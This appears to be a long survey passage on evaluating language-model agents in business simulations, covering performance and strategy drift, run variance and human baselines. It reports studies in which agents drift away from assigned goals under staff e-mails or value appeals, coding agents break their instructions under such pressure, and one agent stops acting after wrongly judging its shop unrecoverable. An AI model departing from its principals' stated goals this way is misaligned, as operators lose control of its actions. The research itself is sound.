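On turn 7 of one run, Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether a contract could meet its deadline, along with a rule to take one contract at a time. On turn 8 it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them. It averaged about seven at once over the whole run, and 7 of its 17 failed contracts would have succeeded with all eight employees assigned. He et al. call this a gap between reasoning and execution. But they had also told every agent to run several contracts at once when possible, so Sonnet was partly following instructions when it broke its own rule.

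The instructions don't explain Grok 4.20's failures. It correctly wrote in its notes that the company had enough money for one more month. When there was only enough for six days, it took a contract from a client whose work it had never finished on time. It had also accepted a contract in March that it had neither completed nor cancelled when the company went bankrupt 81 days later.

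## Do agents get worse as a run goes on?

Some agents clearly do less as a run goes on. It is harder to tell whether they also make worse decisions, because the business also changes during the run.

Drift is a gradual change in an agent's behavior that the situation does not call for, unlike the sudden collapses of 2025. It can affect three things, and each needs its own measurement:

- **Performance.** The agent keeps its plan and its goal but carries them out less well, for example by checking the storeroom less often. One would compare its errors or activity on similar decisions early and late in the run.
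- **Strategy.** The agent changes its plan without a reason, such as dropping half its products while they still sell. One would compare its plans from day to day, then search the records for anything that justified the change.
- **Goal.** The agent starts working towards something other than its instructions. One would give it choices in which two goals call for opposite actions, and count how often it follows each.

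### Why falling profits are not proof

A business's results can worsen during a run even if the agent's decisions don't. A vending machine sells less in February than in June. An agent that buys two months' stock in November will have poor results that month and good results in December. A rival's price cut can reduce profits. In MerchantBench, the number of customers who see a product rises for a while after the agent lists it and then declines, so even a well-chosen range sells less if the agent doesn't change it. Slowing asset growth in AutoVend is ambiguous for the same reasons. A growing market can also hide the fact that an agent is getting worse.

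Shi and colleagues found a way to remove one of these influences from MerchantBench. Each month they rank every product in the catalogue by demand and work out the average rank of the products in the agent's shop. They compare this with the average rank the shop would have had if the agent had kept the same mix of products all year. An agent that sells fans in summer and hot-water bottles in winter beats its fixed mix, while one that never changes its range gains nothing, even if demand for its products rises sharply.

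By the first of these measures, the three people who ran the shop rose from the 56th percentile of demand in June to above the 80th in December and January. The AI agents improved less, or less consistently.

### Agents that do less

In the 2025 Vending-Bench runs, agents used fewer tools per day over time, with a marked drop after about day 120. Backlund and Petersson attribute most of the average decline for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini to runs ending, which left fewer agents active. The busiest agents had also finished before day 120 because of the message limit.

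Individual runs are better evidence. o3-mini spent long periods doing little but skipping to the next day, and its net worth fell around day 150. In its best run, Sonnet kept to the same routine throughout.

By 2026, as Andon Labs reports, the top models on Vending-Bench 2 generally no longer slow down during the year.

MerchantBench measures sustained activity across a wider range of models. The figures below show how often each agent took any action at its decision times during its least active 30 days. ReAct is a minimal loop around the model, while Hermes adds tools for planning, memory and running code.

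| Who runs the shop | With ReAct | With Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45% | 32% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11% | 22% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11% | 18% |

The three people scored 100%. Qwen3.7-Max declined most clearly. With ReAct, it was active at 68% of decision times in the first quarter and 23% in the last. It used more of its remaining tool calls to check for supplier problems and did little to find new products or change prices.

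Doing less isn't always doing worse, though. GPT-5.6 Sol was less active with Hermes than with ReAct, yet finished with about 29% more money.

The evidence on accuracy, as opposed to activity, comes from artificial tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly small or older models on exercises such as keeping account balances through a series of transactions. In the longer runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. One wrong balance makes the later ones wrong too, so part of that fall may come from earlier errors carried forward. When the models could see less text, success fell faster as runs got longer, so a long history was not the main problem in those tasks.

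### Plans that change from day to day

RetailBench examines strategy more directly than the other simulations. Its March 2026 version has three levels of difficulty, with different budgets from the one described earlier. In the easiest, the agent runs a supermarket with five categories of goods, starts with 10,000 and pays 250 a day in rent. The middle level has 20 categories, a budget of 50,000 and rent of 1,000. The hardest adds 20 news items a day and suppliers whose prices and quality change. A run ends when the agent fails to pay rent for five days in a row.

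Zhang and colleagues have the agent write its strategy in two parts. The broad plan states the agent's aims as a manager. The daily plan lists which products to focus on, which supplier to use for each, and which products and news to watch. A language model rates how similar each broad plan is to the previous day's. The similarity of two consecutive daily plans is the number of items that appear in both divided by the number that appear in at least one.

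The researchers then measure how much this similarity changes from day to day. In the easiest setting, the average change was between 0.05 and 0.19 for broad plans and between 0.14 and 0.31 for daily plans, on a scale from 0 to 1. Daily plans were less steady than broad plans for all seven models compared. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents fail over long periods mainly because they can't keep their daily decisions consistent.

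The measure can't support that strong a claim. Suppose an agent concentrates on ten products and replaces five of them every morning. From one day to the next, five products appear on both lists and 15 appear on at least one, so the similarity is always one third. Because it never changes, the agent scores as perfectly stable. Comparing broad plans with daily ones is also doubtful, because a language model rates the broad plans and a formula scores the daily ones. A single average for the whole run doesn't show whether plans became less steady over time, which is what drift would mean.

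The remedy that Zhang and colleagues tested is to let the agent revise its strategy only once a day. It first studies the records without being able to order or change prices. Then it acts, and can't alter the strategy until the next day. They compared this with three existing methods in the easiest setting:

| Method | GLM-4.6 | Kimi K2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy fixed for the day | 52 days | 54 days | 81 days |
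| Agent reflects once a day | 55 days | 58 days | 64 days |
| Agent reflects after every action | 52 days | 52 days | 56 days |
| Plan-and-Act (separate planning and acting) | 48 days | 49 days | 64 days |

On average, shops with a fixed daily strategy survived 63 days, compared with 59 for the next best method. The whole gain comes from GPT-5.2, because the other two models did slightly better when they simply reflected once a day. GPT-5.2's average survival time equals its longest under every method, so each figure may come from a single run.

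None of these results is good. An agent that did nothing could pay its rent for 40 days and would last about 45. A hand-written rule lasted all 180 days, although it had access to parts of the simulation that the agents did not. Agents that barely outlast one that does nothing probably have a bigger problem than unsteady plans.

A better test of strategy drift needs a second business in which the agent has no reason to change its strategy. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) includes one. The agent buys fresh produce for a wholesaler for 90 days. Each business comes in several versions that look identical on the first day. In one version, restaurants and caterers gradually buy less if they receive less than they ordered, while in the normal version short deliveries don't have this effect.

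The agent can protect a customer with a standing instruction to buy any missing goods locally, at about two and a half times the usual price. Between day 14 and day 88, Claude Fable 5.1 raised the share of orders it protected by 13 percentage points in the version where customers leave and by 26 points in the normal version. Because the share also rose in the normal version, the agent can't have been learning from the loss of customers. A growing conversation can't explain the change either, since a new conversation starts each morning and the agent carries over only its notes.

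### Agents under pressure to change goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents stick to a goal when people push them towards another. The agent manages a portfolio for a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Its assigned goal is, for example, to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each available stock serves only one of the two goals. The agent then receives news stories that favor the other goal and e-mails in which staff and investors argue for it, but nobody orders the agent to switch.

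The main score compares the agent's behavior under pressure with its behavior in a run without pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.2.

All four models drifted when their instructions simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was lower emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" almost eliminated the drift. The drift therefore looks less like losing track of the goal and more like an interpretation of instructions that left room for other goals. An employee who keeps getting e-mails from investors about emissions might reasonably conclude that the firm cares about emissions, unless the boss has said otherwise.

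In a harder version, the agent's instructions were to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. Agents drifted more when the profit phase lasted longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 rounds, although in the hardest conditions it was a little slow to sell the old ones. Failing to sell was the more common problem for all the models.

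Arike and colleagues also tested what causes the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with one repeated token, keeping the length the same, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main reason. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies. They take this as a sign that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behavior. The evidence is only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies random text also can't trade, and the score counts not trading as drift.

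Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pressure alone caused almost no drift in these models over 30 rounds. When they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the stated goal.

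Some of the other agents named the right goal but didn't reach it. In the version where the goal switches, they bought the right stocks with new money but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. The score counts those inherited stocks, so it can't distinguish an agent whose goal has changed from one that is slow to sell them.

An agent that resists one kind of pressure may still give in to another. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents broke their instructions more often over time when the pressure appealed to a value such as security. GPT-5 mini, which was steady as a trader, drifted the most towards such values. The number of steps had a much less consistent effect than the pressure did.

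In MerchantBench, an agent can stop pursuing its goal even though nobody tries to change it. On day 104 of one run, Kimi K2.6 decided that its shop could not recover, and it took no action at 355 of the remaining 523 decision times. Shi and colleagues count this as a failure to keep to the goal. It could equally have been caused by a false belief about what was still possible. In that case, the agent needed better information about its shop, and repeating the goal would not have helped.

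### Does experience help?

An agent that has run a shop for 300 days ought to have learned more than one that has just started. To use what it has learned, it has to connect results with decisions it made weeks earlier.

MerchantBench deliberately makes this difficult. The shop pays its supplier as soon as a customer orders, but receives the sale price only after delivery and a further delay. Refunds and bad reviews also come later, so an agent may sell a faulty product for weeks before the complaints begin.

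In the runs Shi and colleagues describe, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 traced complaints to the product responsible and replaced it. Qwen3.7-Plus kept a risky product to observe it longer, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro left its listings unchanged after refunds. The human players removed the product, then searched for a similar one to keep the customers who wanted it.

Memory can also preserve a wrong lesson. One Claude Opus 4.8 agent decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, but in this simulation each product attracts its own customers. The agent went from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. On day 282, a Qwen3.7-Max agent wrongly remembered that the run would end on day 285, and it stopped filling empty places in its shop although 83 days remained.

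Bansal and colleagues measured how often agents act on what they learn. They examined 323 runs in which customers bought less after short deliveries. In 69 of them, the agent wrote down that its own shortages had caused the fall in orders. The agent also protected all six customers within three days of writing the note in only 12 of those. Grok 4.7 wrote such a note in 26 runs and never protected all six customers that quickly.

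Some agents had less to learn because they were already protecting most orders early in the run. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon was protecting all its customers' orders and GPT-6 Astra about 94%. After day 14, none of the nine models showed a reliably larger increase in protection in runs where customers were leaving than in normal runs.

Training can make an agent steadier. Bansal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by having it take over other agents' runs from saved mornings late in the run and rewarding it when it finished with more profit than the original agent. On a business it had never seen, the trained model withdrew protection from customers an average of once per run, down from 5.8 times before training. Runs with losses above $10,000 fell from three in 12 to one in 12. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the gain could be chance.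 The agent still lost about $4,500 per run.

### How to isolate drift

A fair test would give an agent the same decision early and late in a run, with the business in exactly the same state. Otherwise the agent may look worse only because its own earlier mistakes left the business in trouble. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software test in which agents fixed 59% of bugs when they started each one from correct code, but 37% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

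Comparing an agent's decisions on day 10 and day 280 of the same run would not show whether it had become worse, even if it had the same stock and cash on both days. The season would be different, and an agent with 85 days left should order differently from one with 355.

One solution is to vary the agent's experience while keeping the date fixed. Suppose an agent has run a vending machine for 280 days. The experimenter saves the simulation and asks the agent for that morning's order 30 times, restoring the saved state each time. A fresh copy of the same model then takes over the machine on the same morning and also orders 30 times, in the same way. To see which orders are better, the experimenter has a fixed rule run the business after each order and compares the profits.

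The newcomer would not know which suppliers cheat, which could hide any drift in the experienced agent. The newcomer should therefore get a plain record of past prices, deliveries and sales, without the first agent's reasoning. If the experienced agent still orders worse, the likely cause is in its conversation or notes. Peng and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's full history with a reset, shortened or corrected one, which would help identify which part causes the decline.

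Bansal and colleagues' simulator can already restore any morning exactly. Each morning begins with a new conversation, so an experimenter would only need to replace the agent's notebook.

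## Why do identical runs end so differently?

A language model picks its words partly at random, so if an experimenter restarts a simulation 30 times from the same saved morning, the model will not place the same order every time. These differences can become very large over a whole game. Long and colleagues had three models play a 25-week version of the beer game 30 times each, with the same instructions and customer demand every time.

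| Model in all four roles | Average cost | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 1,772 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 2,103 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 406 | 26% | 2,847 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average, so we can use it to compare cheap and expensive chains fairly. GPT-5 mini's worst game cost more than twice its average, even though customer demand was the same.

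People's results vary too. Six student teams that played for 25 weeks had costs between 1,583 and 14,755, a coefficient of variation of about 90%. Long and colleagues excluded a seventh team, whose cost was 79,879, as an anomaly. But each team was made up of different people and played only once, not 30 times, so the figures don't show whether a person is more consistent than an agent.

### Differences that grow up the chain

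Long and colleagues call the pattern behind these costs agent bullwhip. It concerns how much a company's order for a particular week varies from game to game, and occurs when that variation grows from the retailer towards the factory, or from earlier weeks to later ones at the same company. The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a company's orders vary from week to week within one game. A factory that alternates between ordering 0 and 40 cases each week, in the same sequence in all 30 games, has a large bullwhip effect but no agent bullwhip.

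In week 15 of Qwen's games, the retailer's order hardly differed between games, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The distributor's orders also became less predictable as the weeks passed, and repeating the task within a game did not make the agents steadier.

If demand varies between games as well, the variance of an order has two parts:

variance of an order = variance of its average across demand sequences + average of its variance within each demand sequence

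Suppose quiet and busy seasons are equally likely. In quiet seasons, the factory's order for week 15 averages 10 cases, with a variance of 4 between games. In busy seasons, it averages 16, with a variance of 12. The total variance is 17. Demand accounts for 9 of this, which is the variance of the two averages (10 and 16). The agents' own decisions account for the other 8, which is the average of the two variances (4 and 12).

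Telling every company what customers are buying mainly helps with the first part. Long and colleagues isolated the second part by running games in which customers bought four cases every week. Orders still differed between games, and the differences were still largest near the factory.

### How one extra case spreads

Some of this growth happens even if every company orders sensibly. Suppose each company keeps its inventory position at four times its weekly forecast, and moves the forecast a fifth of the way towards each new order it receives. Two games are identical until the retailer in one of them orders one extra case. That puts the retailer one case above its target, so it orders one case less the following week.

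The wholesaler has to replace the extra case it sold. Its forecast also rises by 0.2 cases, which raises its target by 0.8, so it orders 1.8 cases more than in the other game. A week later the retailer's order is one case smaller, and the wholesaler cuts its own order by about two. The distributor and the factory then apply the same rule to the orders they receive.

| Company | First change in its order | Change one week later |
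|---|---|---|
| Retailer | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wholesaler | +1.8 | −2.0 |
| Distributor | +3.2 | −3.8 |
| Factory | +5.8 | −7.4 |

One case at the retailer has become almost six at the factory, followed by a cut of more than seven, even though nobody has panicked or forgotten an earlier order. Long and colleagues prove a lower limit on this growth for a simplified chain of this kind. With the numbers above, if chance moves each company's target by about one case a week, the retailer's orders have a standard deviation of 1.4 cases and the factory's at least 10. Agent bullwhip could therefore affect anyone whose orders are slightly unpredictable, not only AI agents.

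The proof ignores shortages, which can widen the difference between two runs of the real game. If the distributor doesn't have the extra cases, it ships them late, and the wholesaler may build up a backlog that no customer caused. The wholesaler's agent then faces a shortage in one game but not in the other. If it responds with a very large order, it creates a new, bigger difference, and the goods arrive weeks later, when it may no longer need them. By then the agents in the two games face different decisions.

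With the sensible rule, the spread at the factory would level off after about five weeks. If the spread in agents' orders keeps growing after that, the agents are probably overreacting to shortages or undercounting what they have already ordered.

### Why a majority vote didn't help

A common remedy for an unpredictable model is to ask it the same question several times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues did this for every order, first with 10 answers and then with 100. The games still differed widely and included extreme orders. Using the median answer gave similar results.

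They conclude that a poor ordering policy is the cause. In their view, the model overreacts to backlogs and neglects goods on the way, so extra answers only repeat the same bad reasoning. That explains only part of the result, because an agent that made the same mistake every time would have the same high costs in all 30 games. For the games to differ, something must still vary after the vote, and the chain must then amplify that variation.

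A vote still leaves some variation when the model's top answers are almost equally likely. Suppose it answers "12 cases" 55% of the time and "20 cases" 45% of the time. The answer "20 cases" still wins about 38% of votes among 10 answers and about 16% of votes among 100. The four companies place 100 orders in a 25-week game, so a few close decisions are enough to make two games diverge.

Turning down the model's randomness doesn't make runs end the same way either. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero a model should in theory always give the same answer. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents and found that scores varied between runs even at zero. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change the output. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first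 few percent of their text. One agent also did worse at temperature zero, solving 20% of its tasks compared with 31% at its usual setting.

The information in the prompt may also matter. Long and colleagues' example prompt always lists the agent's stock, backlog, latest incoming order, last order placed and last delivery, but it shows goods in transit only in an optional field. If that field was empty in the standard games, the agent could not have worked out its supply line from the prompt, and adding more votes would not have supplied the missing figure.

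### Training and spending limits

Two other remedies worked much better. The first was reinforcement learning. Long and colleagues had Qwen-3 4B play batches of games with random customer demand. Training compared each order with those the same company placed in the same week of the other games, and made the model more likely to repeat orders that led to lower costs. The researchers then tested the model on Sterman's demand pattern in another 30 games.

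The second remedy was the same spending cap as before, which needs no training.

| Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Coefficient of variation | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Spending cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Both remedies halved the relative spread, and training also cut the average cost by 40%. After training, no order reached 100 cases. Adding the cap to the trained model brought only a small further improvement, so a company that can't retrain its model can still get most of the reduction in spread from a simple cap.

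Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of the four companies, using only that company's costs, but the resulting chain cost more than the untrained one. They conclude that training needs information about costs across the whole chain. Their results don't quite support that, because the successful version also judged each order by the later costs of the company that placed it. The difference was that it trained one shared model on the experience of all four companies. Independent firms might therefore need to pool their ordering records to get the same benefit, even if they never calculated their combined costs.

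### The same customers, a different supply chain

Amar reran part of her experiment, MANGO Arena, and found how unstable such results can be. In the GPT-6 Luna games below, a fire destroys the top supplier's stock and stops its production for three periods. Amar divided the variance of each company's orders by the variance of customer demand. The table shows the second round's ratio as a multiple of the first's, so 1 means no change.

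| Company | Demand sequence 1 | Demand sequence 2 | Demand sequence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Distributor | 6.2 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Factory | 1.5 | 16 | 0.6 |
| Supplier | 17 | 14 | 0.3 |

The prompts and the demand were the same in both rounds. In the second, Amar allowed longer outputs and longer waits before retrying a failed request, but no requests failed in these games in either round, so the changes shouldn't have mattered. The retailer's result rose by about a third at most, while three of the results further up the chain rose more than tenfold, much as we would expect from agent bullwhip.

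The rerun changed the apparent effect of the fire. In the first round, Luna's factory amplified demand by a factor of 64 without a fire and 60 with one, which suggests that the fire made no difference. In the second round, the factors were 17 without a fire and 99 with one, so the fire seems to have made the amplification about six times as large.

Some of that contradiction comes from a technical fault. In the first round, 8 of Luna's 288 requests and 22 of DeepSeek's failed, and the simulator treated each failure as a decision to order nothing. Those zeros made the orders look more erratic, and a reader would have blamed the agent. Amar now counts failed requests separately.

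Two findings held in both rounds. Luna and DeepSeek amplified demand more than a rule that passes each order on. DeepSeek also amplified it more than the textbook ordering rule at every company, with or without the fire.

Experimenters can remove some of the chance from such comparisons by reusing agents' answers. Joo and colleagues recorded every answer their agents gave, and the simulator reused an answer whenever an agent met exactly the same prompt on the same demand sequence. Their games with and without a typhoon warning therefore stayed identical until the day the warning arrived. Both games had the same stock and orders at that point, but chance affected them again afterward because the prompts differed.

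### How many runs are enough?

The usual 95% interval around an average is

average ± *t* × standard deviation / √(number of runs)

where *t* is 2.05 for 30 runs and 2.78 for five. GPT-5 mini's standard deviation of 1,772 gives an interval of ±660 with 30 runs and ±2,200 with five. With five runs, then, the same average of 3,927 would be compatible with a true average anywhere from about 1,700 to 6,100.

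For comparing two agents with similar spreads, a common rule of thumb is

runs of each agent ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. The table shows the number of runs needed for each agent, with one or two added where the numbers are small.

| Coefficient of variation | To detect a 50% difference | 20% difference | 10% difference |
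|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (GPT-5 mini) | 14 | 80 | 320 |
| 26% (Qwen-3 4B) | 6 | 28 | 110 |
| 13% (Qwen-3 4B after training) | 3 | 8 | 28 |

Five runs can therefore show that one agent does far better than another, if both are fairly steady, but they can't establish a 10% or 20% improvement. Most adjacent agents on a leaderboard such as Vending-Bench 2 differ by less than that. In the beer game, GPT-5 mini's average cost was about two and a half times Qwen's, but GPT-5 mini varies so much that, by a rough calculation, an experimenter with five runs of each would miss the difference about four times in ten. Even 30 runs aren't enough to separate GPT-5 mini from Llama, because their average costs differ by only 99.

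Studies of coding agents arrive at similar numbers. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting a particular model upgrade takes about 21 runs with each model, and that telling apart the agents it tested on a single model takes 39 to 113 runs of each agent.

Models are easier to rank roughly when their average scores are far apart. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models $80,000 each to run a shop that trades across borders, with ten runs per model in the same simulated market. The models' average final net worth ranged from about $21,000 to $188,000. Differences between models accounted for 65% of the variation in scores, and differences between runs of the same model accounted for the other 35%.

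Pan and colleagues then repeatedly split the ten runs into two random sets of five and ranked the models on each. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.90, and the same three models ranked highest in 98.7% of the splits. So five runs were enough to show which models belonged near the top.

Ten runs of each model were not enough to rank Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which averaged $188,488, $168,867 and $164,204 respectively. Their runs varied so much that three equally good models would typically have had averages at least that far apart. If Gemini's lead over Sol is real, confirming it would take about 136 runs of each.

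More runs in the same market also can't show whether a result holds in another market. Joo and colleagues' best ordering rule gained 7.8 from the typhoon warning on ten demand sequences, with an interval from −6.9 to 26.6. They needed 1,000 sequences to narrow the interval to between 4.6 and 8.1. Running a simple rule that many times takes almost no compute, but a language model has to answer thousands of new prompts.

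### What an average leaves out

Some of the models in Pan and colleagues' test made money on average but lost it in many of their runs.

| Model | Average final net worth | Standard deviation | Runs that lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | $66,641 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | $47,185 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | $117,481 | $18,816 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | $112,278 | $42,644 | 2 of 10 |
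| Claude Opus 4.8 | $93,946 | $36,729 | 6 of 10 |

On average, Opus 4.8 finished with almost $14,000 more than it started with, but it lost money in most of its runs. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 had similar averages, but of the two, only Kimi ever lost money. An investor with a hundred such shops could reasonably rely on the average, since good and bad runs would offset each other, but someone who owns one shop needs to know how often it fails and how badly.

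Reporting the best run makes the variation between runs harder to see. In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had agents run a software startup for 500 simulated days, three times per model. In their main chart, which shows each model's best run, three models finish with more than the $1 million they started with. A second chart, with all the runs, shows that even the strongest models didn't make a profit consistently. A best score also tends to rise with the number of attempts, so a model with ten runs has an advantage over one with three.

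Fan and colleagues report their results better by showing every run, keeping the bankrupt ones in the average, and printing the number of bankruptcies beside it. Four of the 18 models they tested went bankrupt in at least one of five runs.

Even five runs without a bankruptcy are weak evidence that an agent is safe. An agent that goes bankrupt in 45% of runs still has a 5% chance of avoiding bankruptcy in all five. To conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10%, one would need 29 runs without a bankruptcy.

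The worst result usually gets worse as the number of runs grows, so Qwen's worst beer game out of 30 should not be compared with another model's worst out of five. The worst run is still worth reporting next to the average, because a standard deviation can understate how bad the bad runs are. Qwen's worst game cost about three standard deviations more than its average, which would be unusual in 30 runs if costs followed a bell curve.

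For tasks that an agent either completes or fails, Bjarnason and colleagues suggest reporting both the share it solves at least once in several attempts and the share it solves every time. One of their coding agents solved 34% of its tasks on a single attempt, 53% at least once in five attempts, and 16% all five times. A business that will check the work and can try again might care about the 53%, while one that lets the agent act unsupervised should care more about the 16%.

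Two runs can also reach the same result in different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures separately whether an agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of computing and money. In a supply chain, the steps also matter to other companies, because a supplier has to fill each order as it comes, whatever the buyer's final costs.

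## What should an agent's score be compared with?

An agent that reliably ends the year with $16,000 may still be running its vending machine badly. Judging it requires knowing how much the machine could have earned, and the two usual comparisons lead to opposite conclusions. *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell et al., 2025) calls the first Vending-Bench "already saturated, with LLMs outperforming humans", while Epoch AI writes that even the top models capture only a small fraction of "skilled-human performance" on Vending-Bench 2.

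The two claims conflict mainly because the first is based on one person's score and the second on a calculation, though the second version is also harder.

### One person, five hours

The person in the first Vending-Bench played through a chat window, writing text and choosing tools as a model would. They had never seen the task before and had to work it out from the instructions and from what happened as they played. After five hours they had reached day 67 and sold 344 items, and their net worth was $844.05.

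The human participant played sensibly, haggling over prices, buying a wide range of products to see what sold, looking up past sales statistics with the search engine, and noting down suppliers' addresses and account numbers. They didn't notice that sales rise on certain days of the week, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in its best run.

Backlund and Petersson rank this result third, behind the averages for Sonnet and o3-mini. But the person stopped after five hours and the models after 2,000 messages, so their businesses ran for different lengths of time. We can roughly estimate the length of each model's runs by dividing the published average for the day its sales stopped by the published average for the share of the run that had passed by then. In the table below, an idle shop sells nothing and pays the $2 daily fee.

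| Who runs the shop | Approximate days | Idle shop would have | Actual net worth | Gain over idle shop per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 124 | $252 | $2,218 | $15.80 |
| Person | 67 | $366 | $844 | $7.10 |
| o3-mini | 107 | $286 | $907 | $5.80 |
| GPT-4o | 129 | $242 | $335 | $0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | $376 | $373 | $0.00 |

Per day, the person did better than o3-mini, but Sonnet still did about twice as well as the person. GPT-4o lost a third of its starting money, which was slightly better than the result of doing nothing. Haiku's result was about the same as doing nothing.

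Even the daily figure probably understates how well the person did. Any player spends the first days finding suppliers and waiting for deliveries, and those days make up more of a short run. Comparing every run's net worth on day 67 would be fairer. Backlund and Petersson plot the models' scores day by day, so they have the data to do this.

The person's net worth also rose by a dollar per item sold, compared with 49 cents for o3-mini and $1.10 for Sonnet. The person mainly needed to sell more to catch up with Sonnet, and a player on a second attempt, who already has a supplier and knows what sells, might well have done so.

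### Do people vary less than agents?

Backlund and Petersson write that human performance "likely has much lower variance than the models". They had only one human run, which isn't enough to measure variance, so they asked the player, who thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely no matter how many times they played.

This is weak evidence even if the player was right, because profits can vary enormously among shops that never go bankrupt. The comparison with the models is also imprecise. The paper says that every model went bankrupt in some runs, but the lowest net worth in its results is $157.25, so "bankrupt" seems to include agents that stopped trading.

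The person also comes first when the paper ranks players by their worst run. Backlund and Petersson point out that this is unfair, since a model had five chances to do badly and the person had one. If a person and a model were equally good and equally erratic, the person's only run would beat the model's worst run five times out of six.

The student beer-game teams' costs varied widely, but that variation was between different people. An agent's variation across runs should be compared with one person's variation over several plays of the same game. A business owner choosing between an agent and a new employee may care about both kinds of variation, because the owner doesn't know in advance how well the employee will perform.

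### The $63,000 estimate

Andon Labs' standard for Vending-Bench 2 is $63,000 a year, its estimate of what a strong strategy could earn. Andon Labs calculated this figure, and nobody has recorded it as a score. Epoch AI calls it an estimate but treats it as "skilled-human performance" later in the same sentence, and Epoch AI doesn't give the assumptions behind it.

The best agents perform poorly by this standard. Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the November standings reported by 新智元, reached about 26% of the estimate.

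Earning $63,000 in a year means clearing about $173 a day. With a margin of $1.50 per item, the machine would need to sell about 116 items a day to reach that and pay its fee. If it has 12 slots, as in the first version, each slot would need to sell nearly ten items a day, in February as well as June, even though the machine is outdoors. With a margin of $3, each slot would need to sell about five a day.

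The estimate could be about right, but it depends heavily on how much customers will buy at a given price and how little each supplier will accept, neither of which a player can look up. Somebody with access to the simulator's demand model can work out how much customers will buy. Suppliers' lowest prices are harder to work out, because suppliers bargain and some cheat. If the imagined player knows both from the start, $63,000 is closer to a theoretical maximum than to what a skilled person would earn in a first year.

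The difference matters when people use the $63,000 figure to judge how far agents have to go. Andon Labs' trend line rises by $822 a month. At that rate, Gemini's score would take nearly five years to reach $63,000, but about 18 months if a realistic target were half as high. A straight-line projection over five years shouldn't be taken too seriously, but the claim that agents are "a quarter of the way there" depends just as heavily on the $63,000 estimate.

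### Which people should play?

Experts would give a stronger human baseline, but it is unclear who counts as an expert. Someone who runs real vending machines knows what sells outside a San Francisco office. In the first version, however, GPT-4o made up the demand for each product, so that experience would help only where GPT-4o's guesses were close to real demand.

Experience of the trade may also help less than one would expect. Sterman's beer-game players included senior executives, but he had too few usable games to tell whether they did better than the undergraduates. In *Managers and Students as Newsvendors*, Bolton, Ockenfels and Thonemann (2012) gave the same newsvendor ordering task to students and experienced procurement managers, and both groups' orders were pulled towards average demand.

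Practice at the game itself does help people, but slowly, according to Bolton and Katok's *Learning by Doing in the Newsvendor Problem* (2008). Players did better when they had to commit to one order quantity for a series of rounds, which stopped them from reacting to every day's sales. Deck's more recent work found a bigger benefit from experience, so the size of the effect is still uncertain.

Training players individually may not be enough to steady a supply chain's orders. *Learning, Communication, and the Bullwhip Effect* (Wu and Katok, 2006) varied both training and communication. Training improved players' understanding of the game, but their orders became steadier only when teammates could also talk and agree on a strategy. This fits the distrust between players that Croson and colleagues later described. A team that has practised and planned together is therefore much harder for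 a chain of AI agents to beat than the Georgia Tech classes that GPT-5 mini beat.

All this suggests letting ordinary people learn the simulation over several games and recording how they improve, since their practice matters more than their job titles. Their first game gives the novice score and their last game gives the trained score.

### An amusement park with many players

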